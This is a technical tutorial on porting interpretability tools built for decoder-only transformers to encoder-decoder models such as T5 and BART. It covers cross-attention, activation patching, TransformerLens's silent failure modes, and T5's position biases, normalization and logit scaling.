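# Adapting decoder-only interpretability tools to encoder-decoder models: hooks, cross-attention and T5

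## Encoder-decoder transformers, hooks and patching: the basics

Transformers are the type of neural network behind modern language models. An encoder-decoder transformer has two stacks of layers, the encoder and the decoder. The encoder turns an input text into a set of vectors. The decoder generates an output text one token at a time, using those vectors through an operation called cross-attention. GPT-style models are decoder-only, which means they have a single stack that reads a text and continues it.

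Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, layer by layer. Its software lets researchers record the numbers inside a model while it runs, change some of them and measure the effect on the output. Most of that software was written for decoder-only models, so it needs some adaptation to work on encoder-decoder models, which have two stacks. Mistakes in the adaptation often raise no error.

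The best-known encoder-decoder language models, T5 and BART, date from October 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, which treats every task as text in, text out. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presented a model that learns by reconstructing documents from corrupted copies. Decoder-only models now dominate, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* that the field switched without a rigorous comparison. They compared the two designs at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Decoder-only models made better use of pretraining compute, while encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks after instruction tuning and ran more efficiently. Google has also converted its decoder-only Gemma models into encoder-decoder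 ones. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes the first family, T5Gemma. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, December 2025) describes its successor, which is based on Gemma 3, adds image input and comes in sizes from 270 million to 4 billion parameters per stack.

Machine translation uses both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes decoder-only models as the state of the art, but the encoder-decoder NLLB-200 beat the decoder-only Tower+ 9B on every target language outside Tower+'s official coverage. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which aims at 1,600 languages, builds one system of each type from a general language model. Speech recognition relies more heavily on encoder-decoder models. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) calls Whisper,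 whose encoder takes in audio and whose decoder writes text, a widely used foundation model for transcription. Cohere (2026) released a 2-billion-parameter model with cross-attention that ranked first on the English Open ASR Leaderboard that March. The system in Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* (December 2026) also has an audio encoder, but it passes the encoder's output into a language model as if it were ordinary tokens, so it does not belong in this group.

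### One translation from start to finish

Raffel and colleagues illustrate T5 with the input "translate English to German: That is good." and the output "Das ist gut." The plain-text instruction at the start of the input selects the task. The smallest version, T5-small, has six layers in each stack, vectors of 512 numbers, and eight attention heads of width 64 per attention layer, according to Hugging Face's *T5* documentation, part of the most common software library for these models.

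A tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it produces ten: five for the instruction (counting the colon), four for the sentence and its full stop, and one that marks the end. These are the ten source positions. The embedding matrix, a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry, supplies a vector of 512 numbers for each token, so the encoder starts with a 10 × 512 array.

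Each row of the array is the starting value of a residual stream, the vector at one position that every layer reads and adds its output to. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this additive structure to write a decoder-only model's logits, its raw scores for possible next tokens, as a sum with one term for each component. A researcher can then estimate how much a component contributed to a given token's score.

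An encoder layer has two parts, self-attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). Self-attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors at every position:

- a query, which stands for what this position is looking for;
- a key, which other positions' queries get compared with;
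- a value, which holds the information the head will pass on.

The head scores how well a query matches a key. A softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the values, mapped back to the width of the residual stream. The MLP then works on each position separately. In T5-small, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 512.

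Self-attention in the encoder is bidirectional, so the vector at "That" can include information from "good", two tokens later. In a GPT-style model, a causal mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so the vector at "That" could depend only on the instruction and on "That" itself. Raffel and colleagues regard this mask as a needless restriction on text that the model already has in full. The same difference applies to images. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that image tokens in Gemma 3 cannot attend to a question that comes after the image, whereas in T5Gemma 2 a bidirectional encoder processes the image and the question together.

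After the sixth layer, a final normalization rescales each vector to produce the encoder output, which is again a 10 × 512 array. The model computes this array once per input, and it stays the same however many words the decoder writes. In Hugging Face's code, a caller can save the array and pass it back to the model through the `encoder_outputs` argument.

The decoder begins with a single start token, for which T5 uses its padding token. Each decoder layer has three parts: self-attention with a causal mask over the target positions, cross-attention to the encoder output, and an MLP. After the last layer, an output layer gives a logit for each vocabulary entry. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the token with the highest logit, here "Das", and appends it to the decoder's sequence. The decoder then runs again to produce "ist", and repeats until it produces the end token.

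Training skips this loop by using teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the correct translation shifted one place to the right. If each German word is one token, the decoder sees the start token, "Das", "ist", "gut" and the full stop, and has to predict "Das", "ist", "gut", the full stop and the end token. The causal mask hides later tokens from each position, so a single pass covers all five predictions. Teacher forcing is just as useful for interpretability. If two runs share the same target prefix, any difference between their decoder activations must come from the source text or the researcher's intervention, not from a different word earlier in the output. Hugging Face's translation-ready T5 class shifts the target automatically when it receives it as `labels`, but with the bare model class the caller has to do it.

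T5Gemma illustrates how the two architectures differ, because its designers changed as little as they could. According to *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, the encoder is the original decoder-only model with its causal self-attention made bidirectional, and the decoder is the original model with cross-attention added to every block. The encoder and decoder can differ in size. Hugging Face's *T5Gemma* documentation lists a model with a 9-billion-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter decoder, and Cohere puts more than 90% of its speech model's parameters in the encoder. Code that assumes one layer count for the whole model will therefore fail on some encoder-decoder models.

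### The cross-attention equation

Cross-attention is the same operation as self-attention except that its inputs come from two places. The queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder output. Let $x_t$ be the decoder's vector at target position $t$ as it enters the cross-attention layer, and $e_j$ the encoder output at source position $j$. With $n$ source positions, one head adds the following to the decoder's residual stream at position $t$:

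$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a(t,j)\, W_O W_V\, e_j$$

The weights are a softmax over the source positions:

$$a(t,j) = \frac{\exp\big((W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K e_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp\big((W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K e_k)\big)}$$

Many models also divide each product by the square root of the head width before the softmax, and a port has to match this detail. Each head has its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. With $m$ target positions, model width $d$ and head width $d_h$, the shapes are as follows.

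| Quantity | Shape | In the T5-small example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors, all $x_t$ | $m \times d$ | 5 × 512 |
| Encoder output, all $e_j$ | $n \times d$ | 10 × 512 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $d_h \times d$ | 64 × 512 |
| $W_O$ | $d \times d_h$ | 512 × 64 |
| Queries | $m \times d_h$ | 5 × 64 |
| Keys; values | $n \times d_h$ each | 10 × 64 each |
| Attention pattern, all $a(t,j)$ | $m \times n$ | 5 × 10 |
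| Head output, all $\text{out}_t$ | $m \times d$ | 5 × 512 |

The cross-attention pattern is target length by source length, so it is usually not square. The self-attention patterns are square. In this example, the encoder's is 10 × 10, and the decoder's is 5 × 5 with zeros above the diagonal. The library returns one cross-attention array per decoder layer, with dimensions for batch, head, target position and source position. Hugging Face's documentation calls both of the last two `sequence_length`, so it is easy to mistake the array for a square one. The compute required is proportional to the product of the two sequence lengths, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods.

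Row 0 belongs to the start token, and the model predicts "Das" at this position. The row for "Das" therefore shows where the model attends when it predicts "ist".

The vectors $e_j$ have no index for the decoder layer because all six decoder layers read the same encoder output, each through its own matrices, while $x_t$ changes from layer to layer. Nothing the decoder computes can reach the encoder. Apart from the words already written, cross-attention is the only route by which the source sentence can affect the translation. Without it, the decoder is an ordinary left-to-right language model, as Lewis and colleagues note of BART.

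Interpreting cross-attention patterns directly works fairly well in speech. *NPUsper* (2026), a system for running Whisper on phones, averages the weights over all heads in a layer and finds that words attend to short stretches of audio in chronological order. It uses the final layer's pattern to detect hallucinated text. But a source position's contribution also depends on the length of the vector that the weight multiplies, $W_O W_V e_j$, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights alone leave this out. A large weight on a source position is a reason to run an experiment there, but does not by itself establish that the position mattered.

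T5Gemma 2 departs from the equation by using what Zhang and colleagues call merged attention. It joins the decoder's vectors and the encoder output into one list, computes keys and values for both with a single set of matrices, and takes one softmax over the whole list. For the example sentence, the pattern would be 5 × 15, and the weights on the ten source positions would no longer add up to one, because the target positions also receive weight. In a test model, the change cut parameters by 6.5% and lowered average benchmark performance by about 0.3 points. It also leaves the decoder with no separate cross-attention module to attach hooks to.

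### Hooks, caches and patching

A hook is a function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain point in its computation. It receives the activation at that point, which is the array of numbers the model has just computed, and can store it or return a replacement. A named point where a hook can be attached is called a hook point. An activation cache is a dictionary that maps the name of each hook point to its activation from a single run.

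Activation patching combines the two. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it while the model runs on another input. GPT-2, a small decoder-only model, is enough to show the method with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If the behaviour under study is answering "Paris", the prompt about France gives the clean run and the prompt about Italy gives the corrupted run. The code below copies the output of one MLP at one position from the clean run into the corrupted run.

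```python
mlp = model.transformer.h[6].mlp
cache = {}

def save(module, inputs, output):
    cache["mlp6"] = output.detach().clone()

def patch(module, inputs, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, 3] = cache["mlp6"][:, 3]   # position of the country
    return output

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(save)
model(clean_tokens)
handle.remove()

handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(patch)
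patched_logits = model(corrupted_tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" at the last position. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If the patched run gives −2, the patch has recovered a quarter of the gap. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the model holds the information about the country.

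The two prompts differ only in the word that names the country, so both runs need the same computations to parse English and to work out that the next word should be a city. A patch between the runs leaves most of those computations undisturbed, which isolates the part that depends on the country. The result holds for prompts of this type, but the same MLP could be doing something quite different on other text.

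The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary in the clean run. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply the country on its own, restoring one brings "Paris" back, but breaking one in the clean run changes nothing because the other still supplies it. If the model needs both heads, restoring one is not enough, but breaking one loses the answer. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when an earlier head fails, which can hide the earlier head's importance.

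A partial recovery can also be misleading. In the example above, a patch that simply erased all information about the country might bring the logit difference to zero, which counts as recovering half the gap. It helps to check whether the patch also raises the logit for "Paris" relative to that of a third city, such as "Berlin". Information about France should do this, but erasing the country would give "Paris" no particular advantage over "Berlin".

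Nearly all of this code would work on T5, which is an ordinary PyTorch module like GPT-2, but the token that `[:, 3]` selects now depends on where the hook is. GPT-2 processes a single sequence, so the index always selects the fourth token of that sequence. In the translation example, it selects "German" if the hook is in the encoder and "gut" if it is in the decoder.

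## Why interpretability tools assume a decoder-only model

Researchers developed interpretability methods and tools together on GPT-style models, so the code relies on features of those models in many places, such as the index `[:, 3]`. On T5, some of that code stops with an error, and the rest runs but can return a wrong number.

### From GPT-2 to a general library

Surveys of interpretability in language processing used to concentrate on BERT, an encoder without a decoder. Ferrando and colleagues say the success of decoder-only models prompted new methods for interpreting text generators. Researchers also began to trace circuits, subsets of a model's components and connections that account for a behaviour. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) cites indirect object identification and induction heads as early examples. Researchers found the circuit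 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model. The task is to complete "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Researchers also first studied induction heads in decoder-only models. These attention heads continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying the token that came next.

TransformerLens, an open-source library for hooks, caches and patching, came out of the same research community. Neel Nanda created it because he found the open-source tools frustrating after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. Its core features owe much to Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. Its README still describes it as a library for "GPT-2 Style language models". A typical tutorial, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, loads GPT-2 small right after the installation step.

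The open models that became popular later, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, also have a single causal stack, so they suited the library's design. Until version 3, that design centred on one transformer implementation, the `HookedTransformer` class. To add a model, a developer had to reproduce its forward pass in that class and convert its weights to fit. This let an analysis written for GPT-2 work on the other supported models.

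This arrangement became harder to maintain as the number of architectures grew. In the release announcement *TransformerLens 3.0*, the library's primary maintainer, Larson (2026), calls adding models the "single biggest pain point" of versions 1 and 2. Any difference between the rewritten model and Hugging Face's original could hide a bug. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and requests for specific models piled up.

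T5 was too different to fit into `HookedTransformer`, so the developers wrote a separate class, `HookedEncoderDecoder`, reusing existing code. In the June 2024 source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* (2024), the caching function, according to a comment, "was copied directly from HookedTransformer", and the comment on the loading function still mentions BERT's weights. Loading a model triggers a warning that T5 support is experimental until it matches `HookedTransformer` and has a record on real research tasks.

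Version 3 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, introduced `TransformerBridge`, which runs Hugging Face's implementation of a model and attaches hooks to it. Each model family needs only an architecture adapter, which maps its module names onto a standard set. According to Larson, the library went from supporting about two dozen model families at the release of version 2 to 48 architectures. Developers no longer have to rewrite the forward pass, but many of the analysis functions built on top of it are still written for decoder-only models. The migration guide lists `run_with_hooks` and the weight property `W_Q` among the features that work identically on the bridge, but this isn't true for T5.

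### What the code takes for granted

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives the standard components of "typical decoder-only models", which amount to this:

```
embed, pos_embed
blocks.0, blocks.1, ...     each containing ln1, attn, ln2, mlp
ln_final
unembed
```

The `ln` entries are normalization layers, and `unembed` is the output layer. The documentation gives attention scores the shape batch × heads × pos × pos, using the name `pos` for every position axis. The list has no entries for T5's second stack or for cross-attention, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.t5 module* lists as a separate part of the decoder. Seven assumptions follow from the standard list or from the way people use it. The behaviour described below is that of the bridge's source code, except where the older T5 class is named.

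Tools built for decoder-only models assume one input sequence. A GPT-2 user passes the model one text, and the same call runs on T5 without an error. If the caller supplies no decoder input, TransformerLens creates one by putting the start token before the source text and dropping the last source token. In the translation example, the decoder would receive "translate English to German: That is good." as though it were the German output so far. The cross-attention pattern would then be 10 × 10, square like a GPT-2 attention pattern, instead of 5 × 10.

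The older T5 class handles a missing decoder input differently. In the June 2024 code, the decoder input is a required argument, so leaving it out raises an error. In the later documentation, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedEncoderDecoder*, it is optional, and the decoder starts with a single beginning-of-sequence token if the source is a string. Depending on the version, a script that passes only the source might crash, analyse the first output word or analyse a nonsensical translation.

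The loss is wrong even with the right decoder input, because the bridge compares the decoder's predictions with the source tokens. If the source is longer than the target, PyTorch raises an error because the arrays don't fit. Otherwise, the bridge returns the wrong loss without an error. One of the bridge's error messages can also mislead users. `generate(return_cache=True)` raises an error on encoder-decoder models, and the message suggests calling `run_with_cache` on the generated output instead. Following this advice sends the German translation to the encoder. The call needs the English source as its input and the German text as `decoder_input`.

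Decoder-only tools assume that the prediction of interest is at the last input token, as it usually is in GPT-2. The bridge pads batches of text on the left so that `logits[:, -1]` refers to the last real token of every prompt. T5 produces logits only at decoder positions, and what the last row predicts depends on how much of the target the researcher has supplied. With "Das ist gut." as a teacher-forced target, the last row predicts the end token, while the prediction of "Das" is in row 0. A logit difference taken from the wrong row looks normal, so the mistake is easy to miss.

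**One list called `blocks`.** For encoder-decoder models, the bridge uses `encoder_blocks` and `decoder_blocks`. Functions that look for `blocks` react in different ways:

| Call on T5-small | What happens | Error or silent |
|---|---|---|
| `bridge.W_K` | There are no blocks from which to collect the weights | Error |
| `all_composition_scores("K")` | The message is "No attention layers found" | Error |
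| `cache["resid_post", 3]` | The cache has no entry under the name that this shorthand produces | Error |
| `run_with_hooks` with a hook on `blocks.3.hook_out` | The bridge skips the hook and runs the model unchanged | Silent |
| `run_with_cache` with `stop_at_layer=3` | The whole model runs and returns its final logits | Silent |
| `all_head_labels` | The list has 48 labels, but the model has 144 attention heads | Silent |

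The skipped hook is probably the most damaging of these. If a researcher patches a clean activation into the corrupted run under a hook name that doesn't exist, the output doesn't change. The patch recovers none of the gap, so the researcher would naturally conclude that the component plays no part in the behaviour. A recovery of exactly zero at every layer is a reason to check the hook names.

A single list also encourages a single layer count. `HookedEncoderDecoder` builds both stacks from one number, `n_layers`, so it cannot represent a model whose encoder and decoder differ in depth. It also loads weights with PyTorch's strict checking turned off, so missing or extra weights may not cause an error.

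Code that assumes each block has two sublayers, attention and an MLP, has no place for cross-attention. In the June 2024 version of `HookedEncoderDecoder`, the properties `W_Q`, `W_K`, `W_V` and `W_O` collect only the self-attention weights. For T5-small, they cover 96 of the 144 heads and omit the 48 cross-attention heads, which connect the decoder to the source text. Each returned array has a plausible shape, and no error appears. According to the coverage report for that version, the library's tests never ran these four properties.

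The same assumption affects sums over components. In T5's decoder, a sum of the embeddings and the self-attention and MLP outputs omits cross-attention's contribution, which a researcher will notice only by comparing the total with the actual residual stream. Filters on hook names can instead include cross-attention by mistake. A filter for names ending in `attn.hook_out` matches both `self_attn.hook_out` and `cross_attn.hook_out`, so an experiment meant to remove only self-attention can also remove the decoder's access to the source.

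Some interpretability tools assume that the attention pattern is square and causal. For example, a common way to find heads that attend to the previous token is to average the attention pattern along a diagonal. PyTorch will also do this for a 5 × 10 cross-attention pattern without raising an error, but the score is meaningless because the diagonal pairs unrelated source and target positions. Multiplying patterns from successive layers does raise an error when their shapes don't match. However, the bridge's default decoder input has the same length as the source, so the shapes match and there is no error.

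*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, argues that causal attention makes decoder-only models particularly suitable for mechanistic interpretability because information flows from left to right. In the prompts about France and Italy, for example, the activations at "The capital of" are identical in both runs, so there is no need to patch them. In T5's bidirectional encoder, a changed word can also affect earlier positions, so a script that patches only that word and the positions after it will run normally but miss part of the effect. In T5's decoder, a change to the target prefix still affects only the changed position and later ones, but a change to the source can affect every target position.

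Interpretability tools for decoder-only models assume one residual stream that ends at the logits. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to intermediate vectors to see which tokens they favour. `ActivationCache`, the TransformerLens class for stored activations, supports this by collecting the residual stream from the first block to the last. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) contains a warning that the class "will not work with other models" than `HookedTransformer`. On T5, collecting the stream this way raises an error because the names the class looks up don't exist.

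Changing the names to those of the encoder blocks removes the error, but the logit lens still doesn't suit the encoder. Encoder vectors in T5-small have 512 numbers, like decoder vectors, so the output layer accepts them and returns a ranking of the vocabulary. But the model never applies its output layer to the encoder's residual stream, which reaches the decoder only through cross-attention. For this reason, *DecoderLens* (2023) treats the logit lens as defined only for decoder-only models, and runs the decoder on intermediate encoder activations instead.

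Composition scores estimate from the weights how strongly one head's output feeds into another head. In TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, the table of scores is upper triangular because a head can only feed heads in later layers. This treats layer number as the order in which layers run. In T5, however, the encoder's layer 5 runs before the decoder's layer 0, so a port that compares only layer numbers would set the score for this real connection to zero without warning.

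Numbering the decoder's layers from 6 to 11 puts them in the right order but leaves another silent error. The weights collected in `HookedEncoderDecoder` follow this order, so a user can easily calculate a score between an encoder head and a decoder self-attention head, even though the two have no direct connection. An encoder head influences the decoder through the keys and values of cross-attention, and the collected weights omit the matrices that produce them.

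### Was it reasonable to neglect encoder-decoder models?

Developers had good reasons to start with decoder-only models. Most large language models in use have this design, and developers had to write and maintain another forward pass for every new architecture. Code for GPT-2 also needed fewer changes to work on Llama than on T5. When Google announced T5Gemma in July 2025, it acknowledged that decoder-only models were getting more attention, but called encoder-decoder models a popular choice for many real-world applications.

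This justifies working on decoder-only models first. It doesn't show that findings about GPT-2 hold for transformers in general, and it is a poor reason to define mechanistic interpretability as the study of decoder-only models, as *Towards Transparent AI* does. Researchers also haven't usually chosen models by how many people use them. The gallery in the TransformerLens README includes a four-layer transformer without MLPs and a GPT trained on the board game Othello. Researchers studied these models because they were small enough to understand, and a translation model can be that small too.

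This neglect matters most in translation and speech recognition, where encoder-decoder models are still common. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* calls mechanistic analyses of multilingual models "particularly sparse" and names only two earlier ones. Having few encoder-decoder users is also a weak reason to let tools fail silently. An error message for unknown hook names would take a line or two of code and would also help GPT-2 users who mistype a name.

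Since version 3, the effort of supporting other architectures has become a weaker argument for assuming a decoder-only model. A copy of the project's repository on GitCode records a new adapter for MarianMT, a family of 154 translation models with the same block layout as BART. Larson is also developing a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters. An adapter gives researchers access to a model's activations, but functions that look for a list called `blocks` still need separate changes.

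## What a T5 or BART port has to reproduce

A port that rewrites the forward pass, as `HookedEncoderDecoder` does, has to match the original model's arithmetic exactly. An adapter that runs Hugging Face's code inherits that arithmetic, but a researcher still needs the formulas to recalculate attention scores from the weights, split a logit into contributions or simplify the model before studying it. Most of T5's differences from GPT-2 are small and easy to miss. BART has more in common with GPT-2, including biases and learned positions, but it places its normalization layers differently, which has a larger effect on analysis.

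### Attention scores in T5

For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, head $h$ of a T5 self-attention layer computes this score before the softmax:

$$s_h(i,j) = q_i \cdot k_j + b_h(j-i)$$

GPT-2 has no bias term $b_h$, and it divides the product by the square root of the head width, which is 8 for heads of width 64. T5 doesn't divide, because its initial weights are already scaled to have the same effect. PaddleNLP, a language-processing library with its own copy of T5, draws the entries of $W_K$ with standard deviation $d^{-1/2}$ and those of $W_Q$ with standard deviation $(d\,d_h)^{-1/2}$. The entries of a normalized vector have a typical size of 1, so each number in a key starts with variance 1 and each number in a query with variance 1/64. The dot product adds 64 such terms, so its variance is 1, as it is after the division in other models.

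A T5 port that keeps GPT-2's division makes every query-key product eight times too small. If one token's score is 4 higher than another's, the softmax should give it about 55 times as much weight, but after the division it gives only 1.6 times as much. The attention pattern is flatter but still looks plausible. If the port divides the product but not the position bias, distance also counts eight times as much as it should relative to content.

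The appendix of *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gets T5-small's attention formula wrong by including a division by $\sqrt{d}$ and leaving out the position bias. This doesn't affect the results if the experiments ran a standard implementation, but a port written from that equation would be a different model.

T5's linear layers also have no biases, whereas GPT-2's attention and MLP layers all do. This simplifies weight analysis, because the content part of an attention score depends only on the two vectors and the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

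### The position bias

Each T5 stack has a single table of position biases, with 32 rows for different ranges of distance and one column per head, or 256 numbers per stack in T5-small. The table belongs to the first self-attention layer, and every later layer in the stack reuses it. Head 3 in layer 5 therefore has the same position biases as head 3 in layer 0, although the two heads share no other parameters.

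Editing T5's position-bias table changes all the layers at once, so a researcher who wants to remove the bias from one layer has to change that layer's attention scores. In PaddleNLP's code, the array passed between layers also contains the attention mask, which is −10,000 wherever the model must not attend. Setting this array to zero in the decoder would remove the causal mask along with the position bias.

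*On Scalar Embedding of Relative Positions in Attention Models* interprets the bias as a prior distribution over positions. This follows from the softmax, in which each weight is proportional to

$$e^{b_h(j-i)} \cdot e^{q_i \cdot k_j}$$

A bias of −2 multiplies a position's attention weight by about 0.14, whatever the tokens are, before softmax rescales the weights to add up to one.

T5 adds no position vector to its embeddings, so a token has the same starting vector wherever it appears. In the first self-attention layer of each stack, every score is the sum of a part that depends on the two tokens and a part that depends on their distance. In GPT-2, the position vectors affect the queries and keys, so the scores don't separate this way. In T5's later layers, the vectors contain position information that earlier attention layers added.

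Cross-attention in T5 has no position bias. Shuffling the rows of the encoder output and the padding mask together leaves the logits unchanged, apart from rounding. A cross-attention head that attends to source tokens in order must therefore locate each token from the contents of the encoder vectors. Patching a vector from one source position into another also moves any position information the vector contains.

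### The bucket rule

The rows of the table are called buckets. The rule for choosing a bucket differs between the stacks, because only the encoder's self-attention is bidirectional. Let $r = j - i$ be the key's position minus the query's, and let $D$ be the distance between them. The encoder uses

$$16\,[r>0] + \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D < 8 \\ \min\!\left(15,\; 8 + \left\lfloor 8\,\dfrac{\ln(D/8)}{\ln(128/8)} \right\rfloor\right) & \text{if } D \geq 8 \end{cases}$$

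where $[r>0]$ is 1 if the key comes after the query and 0 otherwise. The decoder has all 32 buckets available for earlier positions:

$$\begin{cases} D & \text{if } D < 16 \\ \min\!\left(31,\; 16 + \left\lfloor 16\,\dfrac{\ln(D/16)}{\ln(128/16)} \right\rfloor\right) & \text{if } D \geq 16 \end{cases}$$

T5's encoder and decoder assign a key 20 places before the query to different buckets. In the encoder, $\ln(2.5)/\ln(16)$ is 0.330. Multiplying by 8 gives 2.64, which rounds down to 2, so the bucket is 8 + 2 = 10. In the decoder, $\ln(1.25)/\ln(8)$ is 0.107. Multiplying by 16 gives 1.72, which rounds down to 1, so the bucket is 16 + 1 = 17. A port that uses the encoder's rule in both stacks, as in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/* (2025), reads row 10 of the decoder's table instead of row 17.

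| Distance | Encoder, key before query | Encoder, key after query | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 24 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 26 | 17 |
| 50 | 13 | 29 | 24 |
| 100 | 15 | 31 | 30 |
| 500 | 15 | 31 | 31 |

The last bucket, whose offsets all share one bias, starts at 91 tokens in the encoder and 113 in the decoder. Raffel and colleagues write that this sharing begins beyond 128, but rounding makes it start earlier. A layer can't use the bias to tell apart distances within this bucket, although later layers can combine information from earlier ones to cover longer distances. Row 16 of the encoder's table is never used, because it would need a key that comes after the query at a distance of zero, so a plot of the learned biases should leave it out.

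### Normalization and the MLP

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. T5 uses RMS normalization, which only rescales:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = w \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. PaddleNLP calls the class `T5LayerNorm`, so a reader could easily replace it with an ordinary LayerNorm by mistake.

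Without learned weights, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and RMS normalization turns it into (0.45, 1.34). If a component adds 10 to both entries, LayerNorm still returns (−1, 1), but RMS normalization returns (0.91, 1.08). The mean of a vector in T5, which uses RMS normalization, can therefore carry information that GPT-2's LayerNorm would discard.

T5 normalizes the input to each sublayer and leaves the residual stream itself alone. If $f_c$ is the output of sublayer $c$, the stream before the final normalization is

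$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_c f_c$$

T5-small's decoder has 18 such outputs, three per layer. The sum can fail in 16-bit precision because PaddleNLP clips the stream when a value overflows to infinity, so 32-bit precision is safer for this kind of analysis.

The MLP depends on the version of T5. According to Hugging Face, the original T5 uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while version 1.1 uses a gated layer with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape:

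$$\text{original: } W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x) \qquad \text{v1.1: } W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{GELU}(W_0\,x) \odot W_1\,x\big)$$

Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions, also has the gated layer. A neuron in the original T5 has one input direction and an activation that is never negative, while a gated neuron has two input directions and an activation that can have either sign. A script that ranks neurons by their largest activation could therefore miss strongly negative ones. A hook meant to capture neuron activations should record the product of the two branches, because that is the input to $W_{\text{out}}$.

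Because the ReLU version's layers have no biases, the normalization's divisor only scales the MLP's output and never changes which neurons are active. A researcher can therefore tell which neurons are active from the unnormalized stream and the weights alone, which isn't possible with biases.

### T5's output layer and start token

The original T5 uses one embedding matrix $E$ for the encoder's input, the decoder's input and the output layer. It multiplies the final decoder vector by $d^{-1/2}$ before comparing it with the embeddings:

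$$\text{logits} = E\,\big(d^{-1/2}\,\text{RMSNorm}(x_{\text{final}})\big)$$

For T5-small, the factor is $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. A port that leaves it out produces logits about 22.6 times too large. The ranking of tokens doesn't change, so greedy decoding gives the same translation and the error is easy to miss. But a logit difference of 4 becomes about 90, which makes the top token at each step appear almost certain. The fraction of the gap that a patch recovers is still correct because the factor cancels, but the loss and any comparison of probabilities are wrong.

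Version 1.1 has a separate output matrix and no such factor. A refactor briefly made Hugging Face's library scale the decoder's output for every version of T5, according to the commit message reproduced in SemanticDiff's *Fix T5 v1.1 detection*. The tests missed the bug because they changed settings after the configuration was created, when the library had already chosen the version. The library's release notes for version 5.1.0 (February 2026), *New Model additions*, list the fix. An adapter running on an affected release would return the same wrong logits as the library.

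T5 starts the decoder with its padding token, so a mask that hides all padding also hides the start token. The first target position then has nothing left to attend to, and PaddleNLP's code adds −10,000 to every score in its row. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax, so the position attends to the whole target, including the words the model is supposed to predict. By default, PaddleNLP avoids this by leaving every target position visible, but a researcher who pads a batch of targets and builds the mask by hand has to keep the start token visible.

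### BART normalizes after each addition

BART adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding and applies LayerNorm to the sum before the first layer. Each decoder layer then does the following, where $e$ is the encoder output:

$$\begin{aligned} x &\leftarrow \text{LN}_1\big(x + \text{SelfAttn}(x)\big) \\ x &\leftarrow \text{LN}_2\big(x + \text{CrossAttn}(x, e)\big) \\ x &\leftarrow \text{LN}_3\big(x + \text{MLP}(x)\big) \end{aligned}$$

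The encoder layers are the same without the middle line. In T5, normalization affects only the copy of the stream that a sublayer reads. In BART, it changes the stream itself. Write LayerNorm as $\gamma \odot P v/\sigma(v) + \beta$, where $P$ subtracts the mean, $\sigma(v)$ is the standard deviation of $v$'s entries (ignoring the small $\epsilon$), and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned weights and bias. After two sublayers with outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$, the stream is

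$$x_2 = \frac{\gamma_2}{\sigma_2} \odot P\left(\frac{\gamma_1}{\sigma_1} \odot P(x_0 + f_1) + \beta_1 + f_2\right) + \beta_2$$

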